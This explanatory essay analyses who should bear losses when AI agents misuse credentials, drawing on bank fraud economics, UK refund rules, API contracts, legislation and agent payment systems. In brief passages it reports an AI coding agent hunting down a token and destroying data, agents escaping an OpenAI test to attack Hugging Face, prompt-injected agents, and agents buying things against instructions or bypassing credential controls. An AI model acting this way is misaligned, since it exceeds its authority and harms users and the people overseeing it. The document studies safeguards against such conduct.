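The argument that liability shapes security is older than chip cards. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studied cash-machine fraud in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. British banks tended to insist that their systems were secure and that a customer who complained must be mistaken, careless or lying. Anderson found that most frauds exploited mundane mistakes in how banks ran their systems, such as poor control over staff or over cards in the post, and that criminals rarely needed to break codes.

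In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*, Anderson argued that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands became careless because customers bore the burden of proof, and fraud eventually spread. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they paid for their own failures and so spent the money where it helped.

The same paper uses an example from the economist Hal Varian. People might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer from viruses, but few would pay even $1 to stop their computer from being used to attack Amazon. The owner could prevent the attack cheaply, but Amazon would bear the loss.

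Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of a loss *L* by *d*. It is worth taking if

*c* < *d* × *L*.

But a party that would pay only *s* of the loss has a financial reason to take the precaution only if

*c* < *d* × *s*.

A party that bears only a small fraction of the loss from a misused credential will skip many precautions that would prevent more loss than they cost. Security therefore improves when more of the loss falls on the party with the cheapest effective precaution.

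Anderson's evidence comes from a few countries that also differed in other ways, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to liability. The later American debit figures are at least consistent with the argument. Fraud more than doubled while the issuers, who approve the payments, paid little more per dollar spent than before.

### British refunds for people who were deceived

Britain has since tested the argument on push-payment fraud, in which fraudsters trick the victim into sending money. Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who lose money this way through domestic transfers. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The regulator introduced the rule for Faster Payments, the system that handles most of these transfers.

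The receiving firm has an incentive to prevent fraud because it bears half the loss, even though victims never deal with that firm. It holds the criminal's account, so it can check who opened the account and notice when large sums arrive and leave within minutes.

Firms have to repay up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator first set the limit at £415,000 but lowered it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. If someone loses £100,000, the two firms would normally pay £42,500 each and the victim would lose £15,000. A firm can deduct up to £100 from a claim, and can refuse a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring its warnings. The rule does not cover ordinary disputes about the quality of goods or most payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

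The regulator commissioned a review of the first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Monthly losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Victims recovered 65% of their losses, up from 54%. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, so the estimated net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year.

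The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. It found that fraud fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand, and took this as a sign that the rule had worked. The inference is reasonable, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Many firms also told the reviewers that the rule had influenced their spending.

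These results seem to conflict with UK Finance's figures, in which push-payment losses rose by 19% in 2025. Much of the difference arises because UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the scam happened. People can take a long time to realize that an investment is fraudulent, so many cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rule. This delay could also exaggerate the fall, because Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, before victims had reported every scam from the first year.

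Reimbursement has increased. In the 18 months to March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The 65% figure is lower because it includes losses that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics found that reimbursement rates ranged from 21% to 94% across banks, although some of that variation reflects differences in record-keeping.

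The British rule matters for agents because it doesn't depend on who initiated the payment. Britain moved most of the cost to firms that can look for warning signs, and early evidence suggests that those firms responded.

### What a contract offers an API customer

No equivalent rule protects the owner of an API credential, so the contract with the service usually decides who pays. GitHub's standard terms have long made users responsible for activity under their accounts and excluded GitHub's liability for lost data or profits, including losses from unauthorized access. Amazon Web Services' customer agreement has long made the customer responsible for everything done under the account, authorized or not, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. It also caps Amazon's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

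Such a cap weakens a provider's incentive to prevent losses, even when the provider is at fault. Suppose a business pays $200 a month for hosting, so the cap is $2,400, and losing its database would cost it $100,000. A 30-day restore option would cost the provider $5 per customer per year and lower the annual chance of such a loss by 1 in 1,000. The option would save the business an average of $100 a year but reduce the provider's expected liability by only $2.40, so the reduced liability would not by itself justify the expense.

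These numbers are invented, and a provider may offer the option anyway to attract customers. That works only if customers can tell safe services from unsafe ones before something goes wrong. PocketOS says it didn't know what its Railway token could do, so it could hardly have looked for a safer one. Anderson argued similarly in a 2001 paper that software buyers won't pay extra for better security if they can't recognize it.

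A business may also have to compensate other people its agent harms. The car rental companies that lost their bookings were customers of PocketOS and could seek compensation from it. PocketOS could try to recover the money from Railway or the maker of its coding tool, but if those suppliers had capped their liability, it could owe its customers far more than it could recover.

Someone without a contract can sue for negligence, but has to prove that the defendant took too little care and that this caused the loss. Courts in the United States and England are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, those without injury or property damage, and most losses from API misuse are purely financial.

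Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, advises companies to settle such questions before an incident by covering liability, security, logging and incident reporting in their contracts with agent suppliers. A large company may have the bargaining power to get these terms, but a start-up that clicks "accept" on a standard agreement generally doesn't.

### Insurance for agents

Insurers can pay for some damage without first settling who was at fault. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from AI tools that perform badly. Other insurers were narrowing their cover around the same time, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies.

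A company that uses agents needs to check its insurance policies for two gaps. A general liability policy may now exclude AI. A cyber policy may cover only break-ins, and if the company's own agent deleted data with a valid token, the insurer could argue that nobody broke in.

Insurers can also improve security by making it a condition of cover, for example by requiring backups that no agent can reach. But they first need to know how often losses happen and who will pay for them. Wagman argues that clear liability rules would help, because an insurer can price a risk once it knows who carries it. Card insurers and banks have decades of data on fraud losses, but there is no comparable public record of losses involving agents.

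### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a bill in the US Congress, would regulate agents that act for consumers. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, without co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill followed a discussion draft from June. Warner cited an attack that month on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack.

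S. 5051 is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to let users appoint an outside agent, called a "custodial user agent", to act for them on the same terms as a person. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), defines this agent as software that a user has expressly authorized to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The draft covers consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so it would probably not have applied to Railway.

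The draft would require companies that offer such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid foreseeable harm to the user. It would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. No contract or terms of service could waive these duties. This would be a large change from ordinary API terms, which are mostly written by the provider.

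The draft also gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or develop technical standards for credentials that limit what an agent can do, immediate revocation of those credentials, checks on an agent's identity, and auditable records. These measures are close to the limits that researchers have designed for API credentials. A federal standard could help address the lack of a common format.

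But S. 5051 doesn't settle who pays. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has no rule for dividing losses among users, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent goes beyond its authority, or for determining when an agent's agreement binds its user. It also has no specific answer to prompt injection. The FTC could penalize a provider that broke its duties, but a penalty wouldn't determine who absorbs the cost of one mistaken hotel booking. Under the bill, the FTC would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or honest mistakes.

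The record-keeping duty also has a gap, because S. 5051 would not expressly require the companies involved in a purchase to connect their records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Each record is accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. Without that link, even a clear liability rule would be hard to apply, because nobody could prove which party made the mistake.

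### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Wagman proposes that the loss fall on the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which is also the natural reading of Anderson's argument. Which party that is depends on what went wrong, so no single party should pay for everything an agent does.

| What went wrong | Cheapest preventer | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave a vague or mistaken instruction | User, if the agent showed its plan | State the limit or read the plan |
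| The agent used a credential that its task didn't need | Agent developer, or the company running the agent | Keep that credential out of reach |
| Hidden text took over the agent | Model provider and agent developer | Train the model to resist; restrict what it can do |
| A valid request destroyed data at once | API provider | Offer narrower tokens and a restore option |
| Someone stole the real credentials from the proxy | Proxy operator | Protect the store and limit each credential |

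Users know what they want and can often say so easily. Wagman describes an agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but chooses the wrong weekend, with nonrefundable flights. If the user typed the wrong date, they could have prevented the loss. But if the agent misread the right date, the user could have prevented it only by constantly checking the agent's work, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. Users also can't see hidden text on a web page or judge how well a model resists it.

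**The agent developer** builds the software around the model and decides which tools the agent gets and when it has to stop and ask. One developer can add a precaution, such as a pause before any nonrefundable purchase, for thousands of users. A company that assembles its own agent acts as its own developer, so it already bears many of the losses it could prevent.

**The model provider** can improve resistance to prompt injection for every agent that uses the model, which developers can't easily do themselves. But the provider usually doesn't know which credentials an agent has or what they permit, so if it had to pay for every loss, it would often be insuring against risks it couldn't assess. Liability would make more sense for failures the provider could have measured and reduced, such as releasing a model that did much worse than its published test results suggested.

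**The API provider** can guard against many destructive actions with the least effort. Railway could add a restore option once, and every customer would benefit, whether the damage came from an agent, an employee or a thief. The provider can't easily judge whether a well-formed request matches the user's wishes, because it never sees the task.

The proxy operator should bear the loss if the proxy sends a real token to an unapproved address or intruders copy its stored tokens, because the operator was best placed to prevent either failure. The operator should not be responsible when a hijacked agent sends a permitted request to GitHub, since the proxy has worked as designed. Many companies both operate the proxy and own the agent, so they bear the loss whichever role is held responsible.

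In many of these cases the attacker is the obvious party to blame, but attackers are hard to find and may be in another country. Some incidents, such as the one at PocketOS, have no attacker.

Often, several parties could each have prevented the same loss. For example, PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, its coding agent went looking for one, and Railway deleted the storage immediately. Working out each party's exact share of the blame could cost more than the loss. Britain avoids this by splitting losses evenly between the sending and receiving banks. The even split is crude because one bank is sometimes much more at fault, but both banks know in advance that poor controls will cost them money.

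The EMV liability shift suggests a rule that would fit APIs better. An API provider could bear a set share of a loss if it offered only full-access tokens and no way to restore deleted data. If it offered narrower tokens and data recovery but the customer chose a full-access token, the customer would bear the loss. Each side could then reduce its liability by taking the precautions it controls. A standards body would have to define those precautions, which is harder for thousands of different APIs than for card terminals.

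Someone would also have to impose the liability rule, as the card networks do for payments. Wagman argues that private standards for agents are weak on liability because every company involved would rather someone else paid. Large customers could demand such terms in their contracts, but consumers and small businesses would probably need a law.

### Careless users and withdrawn services

Customers may take less care when someone else pays for their losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Banks and payment firms raised this objection to the British refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of reckless behavior so far, and firms have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer took too little care.

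This evidence is reassuring but limited. In survey data that Frontier Economics cites, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. Fraud is also distressing, even for people who get their money back.

Moral hazard would probably be worse for businesses that run agents. A company saves time every day by giving an agent a broad token, and it would also save money if someone else paid for the damage. It would certainly read the liability terms, so it would know when it was protected. It might also blame its agent for a costly decision that an employee made, and the log would show the same valid token either way.

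Insurers and regulators already have ways to leave part of a loss with the customer, who decides how much authority to grant the agent. The customer can bear the first part of each loss, as with the £100 deduction in Britain. The provider can also owe less, or nothing, if the customer ignored a clear warning or turned off a safeguard. For a company, £100 would be too small to matter, so its share would have to grow with the size of the loss or with how much authority the token grants.

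The other objection is that liability would reduce supply. A provider that faced a $100,000 claim from a customer paying $200 a month might raise its prices, block agents or close the API. Someone who gives away an open-source proxy would have even less reason to continue. British payment firms made a similar prediction, and the regulator reports no market exits. But their total refunds didn't rise, because fraud fell, and banks earn money from their customers in many ways that a free API doesn't.

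This objection is a good reason for limits on liability, though not for the very low limits that are now common. In the hosting example, a liability cap of $10,000 would raise the restore option's value to the provider from $2.40 to $10 a year. That exceeds its $5 cost, so the provider would have a reason to add it. A customer facing a $100,000 loss would still bear most of it, and so would have a reason to keep backups. An exemption for unpaid volunteers would protect open-source projects without excusing companies that sell their software.

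Under today's contracts, a company that runs an agent usually bears the losses the agent causes it. Premise 6 is therefore partly true for that company, since it chooses the agent's credentials and can keep separate backups. The premise is false where only a provider with little liability can prevent the loss cheaply. It is also false for people who never chose the agent, such as a driver who arrives to collect a car and finds the booking gone.

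## What banks and card networks did when agents began to pay

An agent's card payments have most of the protections that API credentials lack. Each payment is one narrow kind of action, the issuer can decline it, a chargeback can reverse it, and long-standing rules determine who bears many of the losses. Shopping is therefore where hiding the credential is most likely to be enough to make an agent safe.

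In October and November 2026, American banks and card networks had to decide which credentials they would accept from agents. A customer could give an agent a bank login, a card number or a payment token with limits, and the institutions treated the three very differently.

### The bank login

An online banking username and password permit far more than a card number does. Whoever has them can usually read years of statements, pay bills and send transfers. A transfer is a push payment, so it has no chargeback, and in the worst case the customer loses roughly the whole balance.

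JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on the bank's October 13 earnings call that it would not let "just any outside agent" in, because of the risk to customers and to the bank. A JPMorgan spokesperson quoted in *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) said the bank refuses access when it detects an outside agent trying to use a customer's banking credentials. The bank does support data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts.

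According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum described the policy more narrowly, saying JPMorgan blocks some services that use shared logins to let agents move money. He called that practice insecure. The executives warned that customers could be liable if an agent with their credentials did something they didn't want. Regulation E treats a customer who lends someone a debit card the same way. JPMorgan said it was working on a safer way for agents to get access.

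*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on October 22, reported that major banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents permission and a login, although most banks' rules require people to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun to block agents, and Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them.

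Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The denial doesn't contradict the rest of the report, because Morgan Stanley may have blocked agents as a precaution, and a bank might not call an agent rogue if the customer had given it access.

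A bigger problem with the report is that many of the banks couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to tell whether the user had authorized them. Without seeing the customer's instructions, a bank can't know whether an agent exceeded them, and the customer may have requested a transfer that looks unprompted. The report is therefore good evidence that agents were operating in customers' accounts and that banks were alarmed, but weak evidence of how often agents exceeded their instructions.

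The same difficulty helps explain why banks blocked agents altogether. A customer's agent working as intended, the same agent hijacked by a prompt injection, and a thief's software using a stolen password can all look alike to the bank, since each is a program that logs in correctly. A credential proxy could make shared logins safer by keeping the password from the agent, but the bank would still receive the same correct password followed by the same transfer.

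Most banks have given agents read-only access or are moving toward it, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access. Meta's personal agent, Muse, launched in September, gets financial information in a similar way. Hong reports that users connect their accounts through Plaid, an open banking provider, to share balances, transactions and investment holdings.

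Read-only access prevents an agent from emptying the account, but an agent that can also send e-mail could still leak the customer's financial history.

Some institutions let agents do more. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Users could ask these assistants to analyze a portfolio or place a trade, but had to approve each trade themselves. The assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money, so a hijacked assistant couldn't send a customer's savings to a stranger, though a bad trade could still lose money.

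Better identification would also help banks. Meta and Sierra, a customer service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy, through which a personal agent would identify itself and get the customer's permission. An agent can log in with a customer's password without identifying itself, but a bank could refuse any software that does so. Even then, the bank would know whose agent it was dealing with but not whether the customer wanted a particular transfer.

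### The card number

JPMorgan also blocks agents from using customers' card numbers, even though a card number is a much narrower credential than a bank login. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of November 13 that the bank stops purchases when customers have given an agent their card number. The Journal also found that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

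JPMorgan's decision affects a large part of the market. The bank is the largest credit card issuer in the United States by purchase volume and the largest merchant acquirer, according to American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*. Agents' use of other banks' cards doesn't prove that those banks approve. The banks may have decided that their fraud scoring and dispute rules are good enough, or they may not recognize many of the purchases as an agent's.

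A card number works at almost any online shop, up to the credit limit, and the payment doesn't show what the customer told the agent to buy. The company behind the agent may also store the number, and stolen numbers remain valuable. Hong describes a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them.

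When an agent pays, the issuer can still decline a suspicious purchase, and the customer keeps the usual protection against theft. A bank that blocks agents loses business, since a customer whose Chase card fails can give the agent another bank's card.

As a compromise, Stripe gives the agent a virtual card that works only once. The agent can type the card number into an ordinary checkout form, so the shop doesn't have to change its website, and a thief who copies the number after the purchase can't use it. But merchants told the Journal that the card networks class these cards as commercial, which makes them more expensive to accept. Merchants therefore pay for a protection that mostly benefits the cardholder and the issuer.

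JPMorgan is open to agents that pay. American Banker reports that the bank has partnered with the software company Mirakl to let agents work with merchants' product catalogs. In an interview with This Week in Fintech, J.P. Morgan's payments business said it wanted clear consent from the customer at the start and enforceable limits on amount, frequency and time, tied to the specific transaction. It described tokenization and fraud controls as "another enforcement layer", so it treats hiding the card number as an addition to consent and limits.

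### The limited token in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on the day the Journal's report appeared. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay for things without access to the card number. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes a purchase:

1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
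2. When the dot is ready to buy something, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The card network issues a payment token, with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The token goes through the shop's existing checkout in place of a card number, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

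The network issues the token only after the user approves the purchase, so an agent acting without approval has no token to pay with. If the network also ties the token to the shop and the total, as Stripe's shared payment tokens do, a hijacked agent can't use it at another shop or for a larger amount.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says users keep their card's rewards and its protections "for eligible disputes". A customer whose order never arrives should therefore have the same right to a chargeback as any other cardholder. Merchants remain responsible for delivery and returns.

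Fraud scoring may at first hinder agent payments more than it helps. Retailers have spent years building systems to stop automated purchases, which may now reject an agent even when its user has approved everything. OpenAI asks shops to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, and is working with several fraud-scoring companies. For now, OpenAI offers the wallet only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, so little is known about how it works on a large scale.

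The wallet hides the card number from the agent, but OpenAI still requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI may want that check partly to earn users' trust, but the card networks also have rules, and hiding the card number doesn't satisfy any of the ones Visa sets for companies that let users buy through agents. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, these companies must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records.

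Wagman argues that requiring approval for every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because it makes the agent "a faster checkout button". That description is a little unfair, since a dot can also search for and compare products, which is often most of the work. But the criticism is right about routine purchases, because someone who wants an agent to reorder paper towels whenever they run out doesn't want to approve each order. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time.

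If the user approves an instruction in advance instead of approving each purchase, someone has to turn that instruction into conditions that other companies' software can check.

### Google's mandates and American Express's record of intent

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. The protocol uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user authorized an agent to buy or do. As announced, it had three kinds of mandate for different points in a purchase.

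A cart mandate covers a purchase that the user approves on the spot. Suppose a user asks for white running shoes and the agent finds a pair for $90. The shop signs an offer that lists the shoes and the price. When the user approves the offer, their device signs it too. If anyone then changes the shoes or the price, the signatures no longer match.

An intent mandate covers a purchase the agent will make while the user is away. For example, a user who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale can sign a mandate in advance for two tickets to a named concert, at no more than $200 each. The agent can then buy tickets that meet those conditions without asking again.

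The card network and the issuer receive a payment mandate showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present. Banks lacked this information when agents logged in with customers' passwords.

American Express announced a similar system in October 2026, the Intent Intelligence Framework. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent's software sends American Express the customer's instructions and limits, such as the name of a shop, a maximum budget or a preferred product.
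2. The customer confirms their identity and approves the instructions as the agent has recorded them.
3. American Express creates an identification number for this intent and a "Proof of Intent Token" that contains the main limits.
4. The agent uses that token to obtain a payment credential, which takes the place of the card number at checkout.
5. American Express can use the same records later to detect fraud or settle a dispute.

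Hannah Bozian, an American Express vice president, gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for white Nike sneakers in size 42. If the agent tries to buy Adidas shoes instead, American Express can block the purchase.

In an ordinary card payment, the issuer learns the shop and the amount, but usually not which shoes were bought. American Express therefore needs a description of the order. If the agent supplies it, the agent could describe Adidas shoes as Nikes, either by mistake or because it has been hijacked. A list signed by the shop, as in Google's protocol, would be better evidence, although a dishonest shop could still lie about what it was selling.

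The limits also cover only what the customer thinks to include. American Express expects agents to reorder household goods such as toilet paper with few conditions apart from price and pack size. That is reasonable for toilet paper, because a bad order costs a few dollars, but the same loose instruction would be risky for a laptop.

### Two purchases that went wrong

Two hypothetical cases test these systems. In Fortune's example, a user wants an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. In Wagman's, an agent arranging a $5,000 family holiday books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

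| What the agent has | The shirt | The holiday |
|---|---|---|
| A card number, or a login to a shop with a saved card | The purchase goes through | The bookings go through |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user sees an unwanted purchase and can refuse it | The user can refuse if the screen shows the problem |
| A mandate or recorded intent, approved in advance | The agent has no permission to buy, so it gets no payment credential | The bookings go through unless they break a recorded limit |

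A system that requires permission for each task should handle the shirt easily, because the wallet would show the user an approval screen for something they never asked to buy. Some people would approve it out of habit, as Claude's users approve nearly all single permission requests, but an unexpected purchase with a price on it is probably easier to notice than a line of code.

In Fortune, the researcher Aashis Luitel explains why the purchase goes through without such a system. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the agent still has a valid OAuth token that permits checkout. The instruction not to buy exists only in the AI company's records, so the shop accepts the token and ships the shirt.

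Luitel proposes that the AI company turn each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the agent could be allowed to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or pass spending power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. The company would then sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task, so that the shop and the payment service could check who issued it and whether anyone had changed it.

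Luitel argues that this can settle disputes only if the companies also link their records of the same purchase, check the limits before each action, and make later changes to the records detectable. Linking the records is difficult because a shop may recognize the AI company but not the particular agent, and the payment service may identify the same customer differently.

All of these systems control only the payments that go through them. If an agent can log in to a shop that has saved the user's card, it can press the ordinary "buy" button without involving the wallet or the mandate, much as a coding agent that finds a forgotten key can bypass the credential proxy. To prevent such purchases, the shop would have to recognize agents and refuse those without a mandate.

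Requests like the one for the shirt are probably more common. In an American Express survey that Begeek cites, 66% of American respondents said they were ready to use an agent to find the best price, and 61% were considering using one for recommendations in the next 12 months. Neither figure shows that people want the agent to pay.

The holiday is a much harder case than the shirt. The shop, the network and the issuer can all check whether the mandate permits what the agent buys, but the user cares whether they will be happy with it. The shirt mandate permits no purchases, so anything the agent buys fails the check. The holiday costs less than $5,000, so if that is the only recorded limit, it passes even though the user would not be happy with it.

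Adding conditions makes *M* smaller. Suppose eight combinations of flights and hotels cost less than $5,000, and the family would be happy with three of them. Fixing the weekend might remove three of the five bad options, and requiring a hotel within a ten-minute walk of the beach might remove the other two. But banning nonrefundable bookings as well might remove two of the three good options, because the cheapest fares are often nonrefundable.

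Wagman suggests a better condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which keeps the good options available but requires the agent to ask one question. An IMF note on agents in payments similarly lists tiered approval, in which a person is more involved in some decisions than in others, among emerging safeguards. Tiered approval would suit the holiday well, because the agent could book a refundable hotel without asking and stop for approval before booking the flights.

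No user will think of every condition, though. Few people would specify that an airline's agent must not remove their baggage allowance in exchange for a lower price. Users who listed every preference, or named the exact flights and hotel, would be doing most or all of the planning themselves.

An approval screen for each booking catches some of these problems. The wrong weekend should be visible if the screen shows the dates, but a missing bag is harder to notice because it is an omission. The hotel's distance from the beach is unlikely to appear. Even a careful user would need the agent to point out how the booking differed from the request, but an agent that had misunderstood the request might not detect the difference.

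A business can give equally loose instructions. Michael Lozanoff, head of merchant services at J.P. Morgan Payments, gave Tearsheet the example of an agent told to "reorder office supplies". If an item is out of stock, the agent may buy a more expensive one instead. The company authorized a purchase, but may have wanted the agent to wait.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that someone with the user's signing key, which is normally kept on the user's device, approved that exact record and that nobody has changed it since. If the mandate allowed $200 and the agent spent $300, the record is enough to show that the agent exceeded its limit. Without a signed mandate, a shop or an AI company would find it harder to claim that the user had asked for the shirt.

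A signature doesn't prove that the user read or understood the record. Wagman points out that it also can't prove that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. The IMF note divides an agent's payment into forming an intent, authorizing the action and settling the payment. A signature secures the authorization, but the holiday went wrong in the first step, when the agent turned the family's wishes into a plan.

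A signed mandate can even count against the user. Suppose the family said "the last weekend in June" and the agent wrote down the first. If they signed without noticing, the record would show they had authorized the wrong dates. To show the agent made the mistake, they would also need the original conversation, so the AI company has to keep it.

An agent's incentives are harder to check than its calculations. OpenAI takes no share of wallet purchases at launch, but a company that later earned fees or advertising money from merchants would have a reason to steer users toward those merchants. An agent could choose a more expensive hotel that paid a commission and still satisfy every condition in the mandate. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, like the rules that require brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts and act in their clients' best interest. This would work better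 than adding another field to the mandate, because users can't set limits on an influence they don't know about.

### Who pays for the agent's mistake

Existing dispute rules fit the shirt purchase better than the holiday bookings. The user can at least argue that nobody authorized the shirt, though the shop has a valid order from the user's account. The holiday is harder to dispute because the user authorized the payments and each merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so neither fraud nor non-delivery describes the problem.

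Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* calls American Express the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI, but doesn't explain what counts as incorrect. The Adidas shoes would be an obvious example, because American Express can compare the purchase with a recorded instruction. A claim for the holiday would be harder if the recorded limits had mentioned only the budget.

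The protection may be cheap to offer for now. American Express says it has seen no increase in disputes from agents' purchases. This is mildly reassuring, but agents can't be making many purchases yet, and some customers may not bother to dispute a small mistake.

Elsewhere, the customer bears the loss by default. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that if a customer authorizes an AI to act, banks hold the customer responsible for the result. JPMorgan's executives gave a similar warning about shared logins. Painter advises giving agents read-only access where possible and letting them spend only from a separate account with a small balance. That account works like a limited token, because the agent can't lose more than the balance.

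Making the customer pay is reasonable when the instruction was careless, but it is unfair in the shirt example, because the customer gave a clear instruction and had no way to enforce it.

In November, an enforcement attorney from New York took the opposite view on a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. The attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The panel also discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

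The attorney's rule works well for the shirt purchase. The AI provider had the user's instruction, built the software that failed to follow it, and could have blocked purchases during a search task. The user couldn't have done anything more, and neither the shop nor the bank knew about the instruction.

How the rule applies to the holiday depends on whether the agent exceeded its instructions or merely interpreted them badly. If the family gave the right dates, the agent exceeded its instructions when it booked the flights. If they asked only for "a hotel near the beach", a hotel 40 minutes away is a poor choice but arguably within the instructions. The provider also keeps the record of the conversation, so it might save money by keeping poor records. A liability rule could prevent this by making the provider pay unless it can show that the user approved the purchase. That burden of proof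 might make AI providers more careful, as Anderson argued it did for American banks with cash machines.

The panel noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase, which follows from the differences between Regulations Z and E. Two users whose agents made the same mistake could therefore get different results if one agent paid by credit and the other by debit.

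A user can also sue the company behind the agent. Goodwin says that following the networks' rules will probably protect the company from the networks' fines, but not from customers' claims that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority. A family might sue over a $5,000 loss, but hardly anyone would sue over a $30 shirt. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky". Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law.

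Wagman's rule that whoever could have prevented a loss most cheaply should pay for it supports the attorney's position on the shirt. Under the same rule, the family might have to pay for the hotel if a few extra words would have avoided the mistake, and the airline might have to pay for the bags if its agent had hidden the change.

### The same controls for API keys

Banks, card networks and OpenAI all wanted more protection than hiding credentials from agents would provide. Banks that worried about agents having full logins moved toward read-only access. OpenAI and the card networks hid the card number from the agent and required approval for each purchase. American Express records what the customer wants before providing a payment credential.

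An operator can make the same changes for other credentials. A coding agent can use a read-only GitHub token for everyday work and get a write token only after someone has approved a particular change. An agent that manages web addresses doesn't need a credential that can delete a database. JPMorgan Chase takes a similar approach to its own agents. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the bank lists practices that include giving agents the least authority they need, enforcing limits while they run, and escalating higher-risk actions for a decision.

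The banks' example is limited evidence, because the blocks are recent and no published figures show whether they have prevented losses. But JPMorgan has the fraud scoring, dispute procedures and legal rules that most API providers lack, and it still decided it could not safely accept every agent with a valid password.

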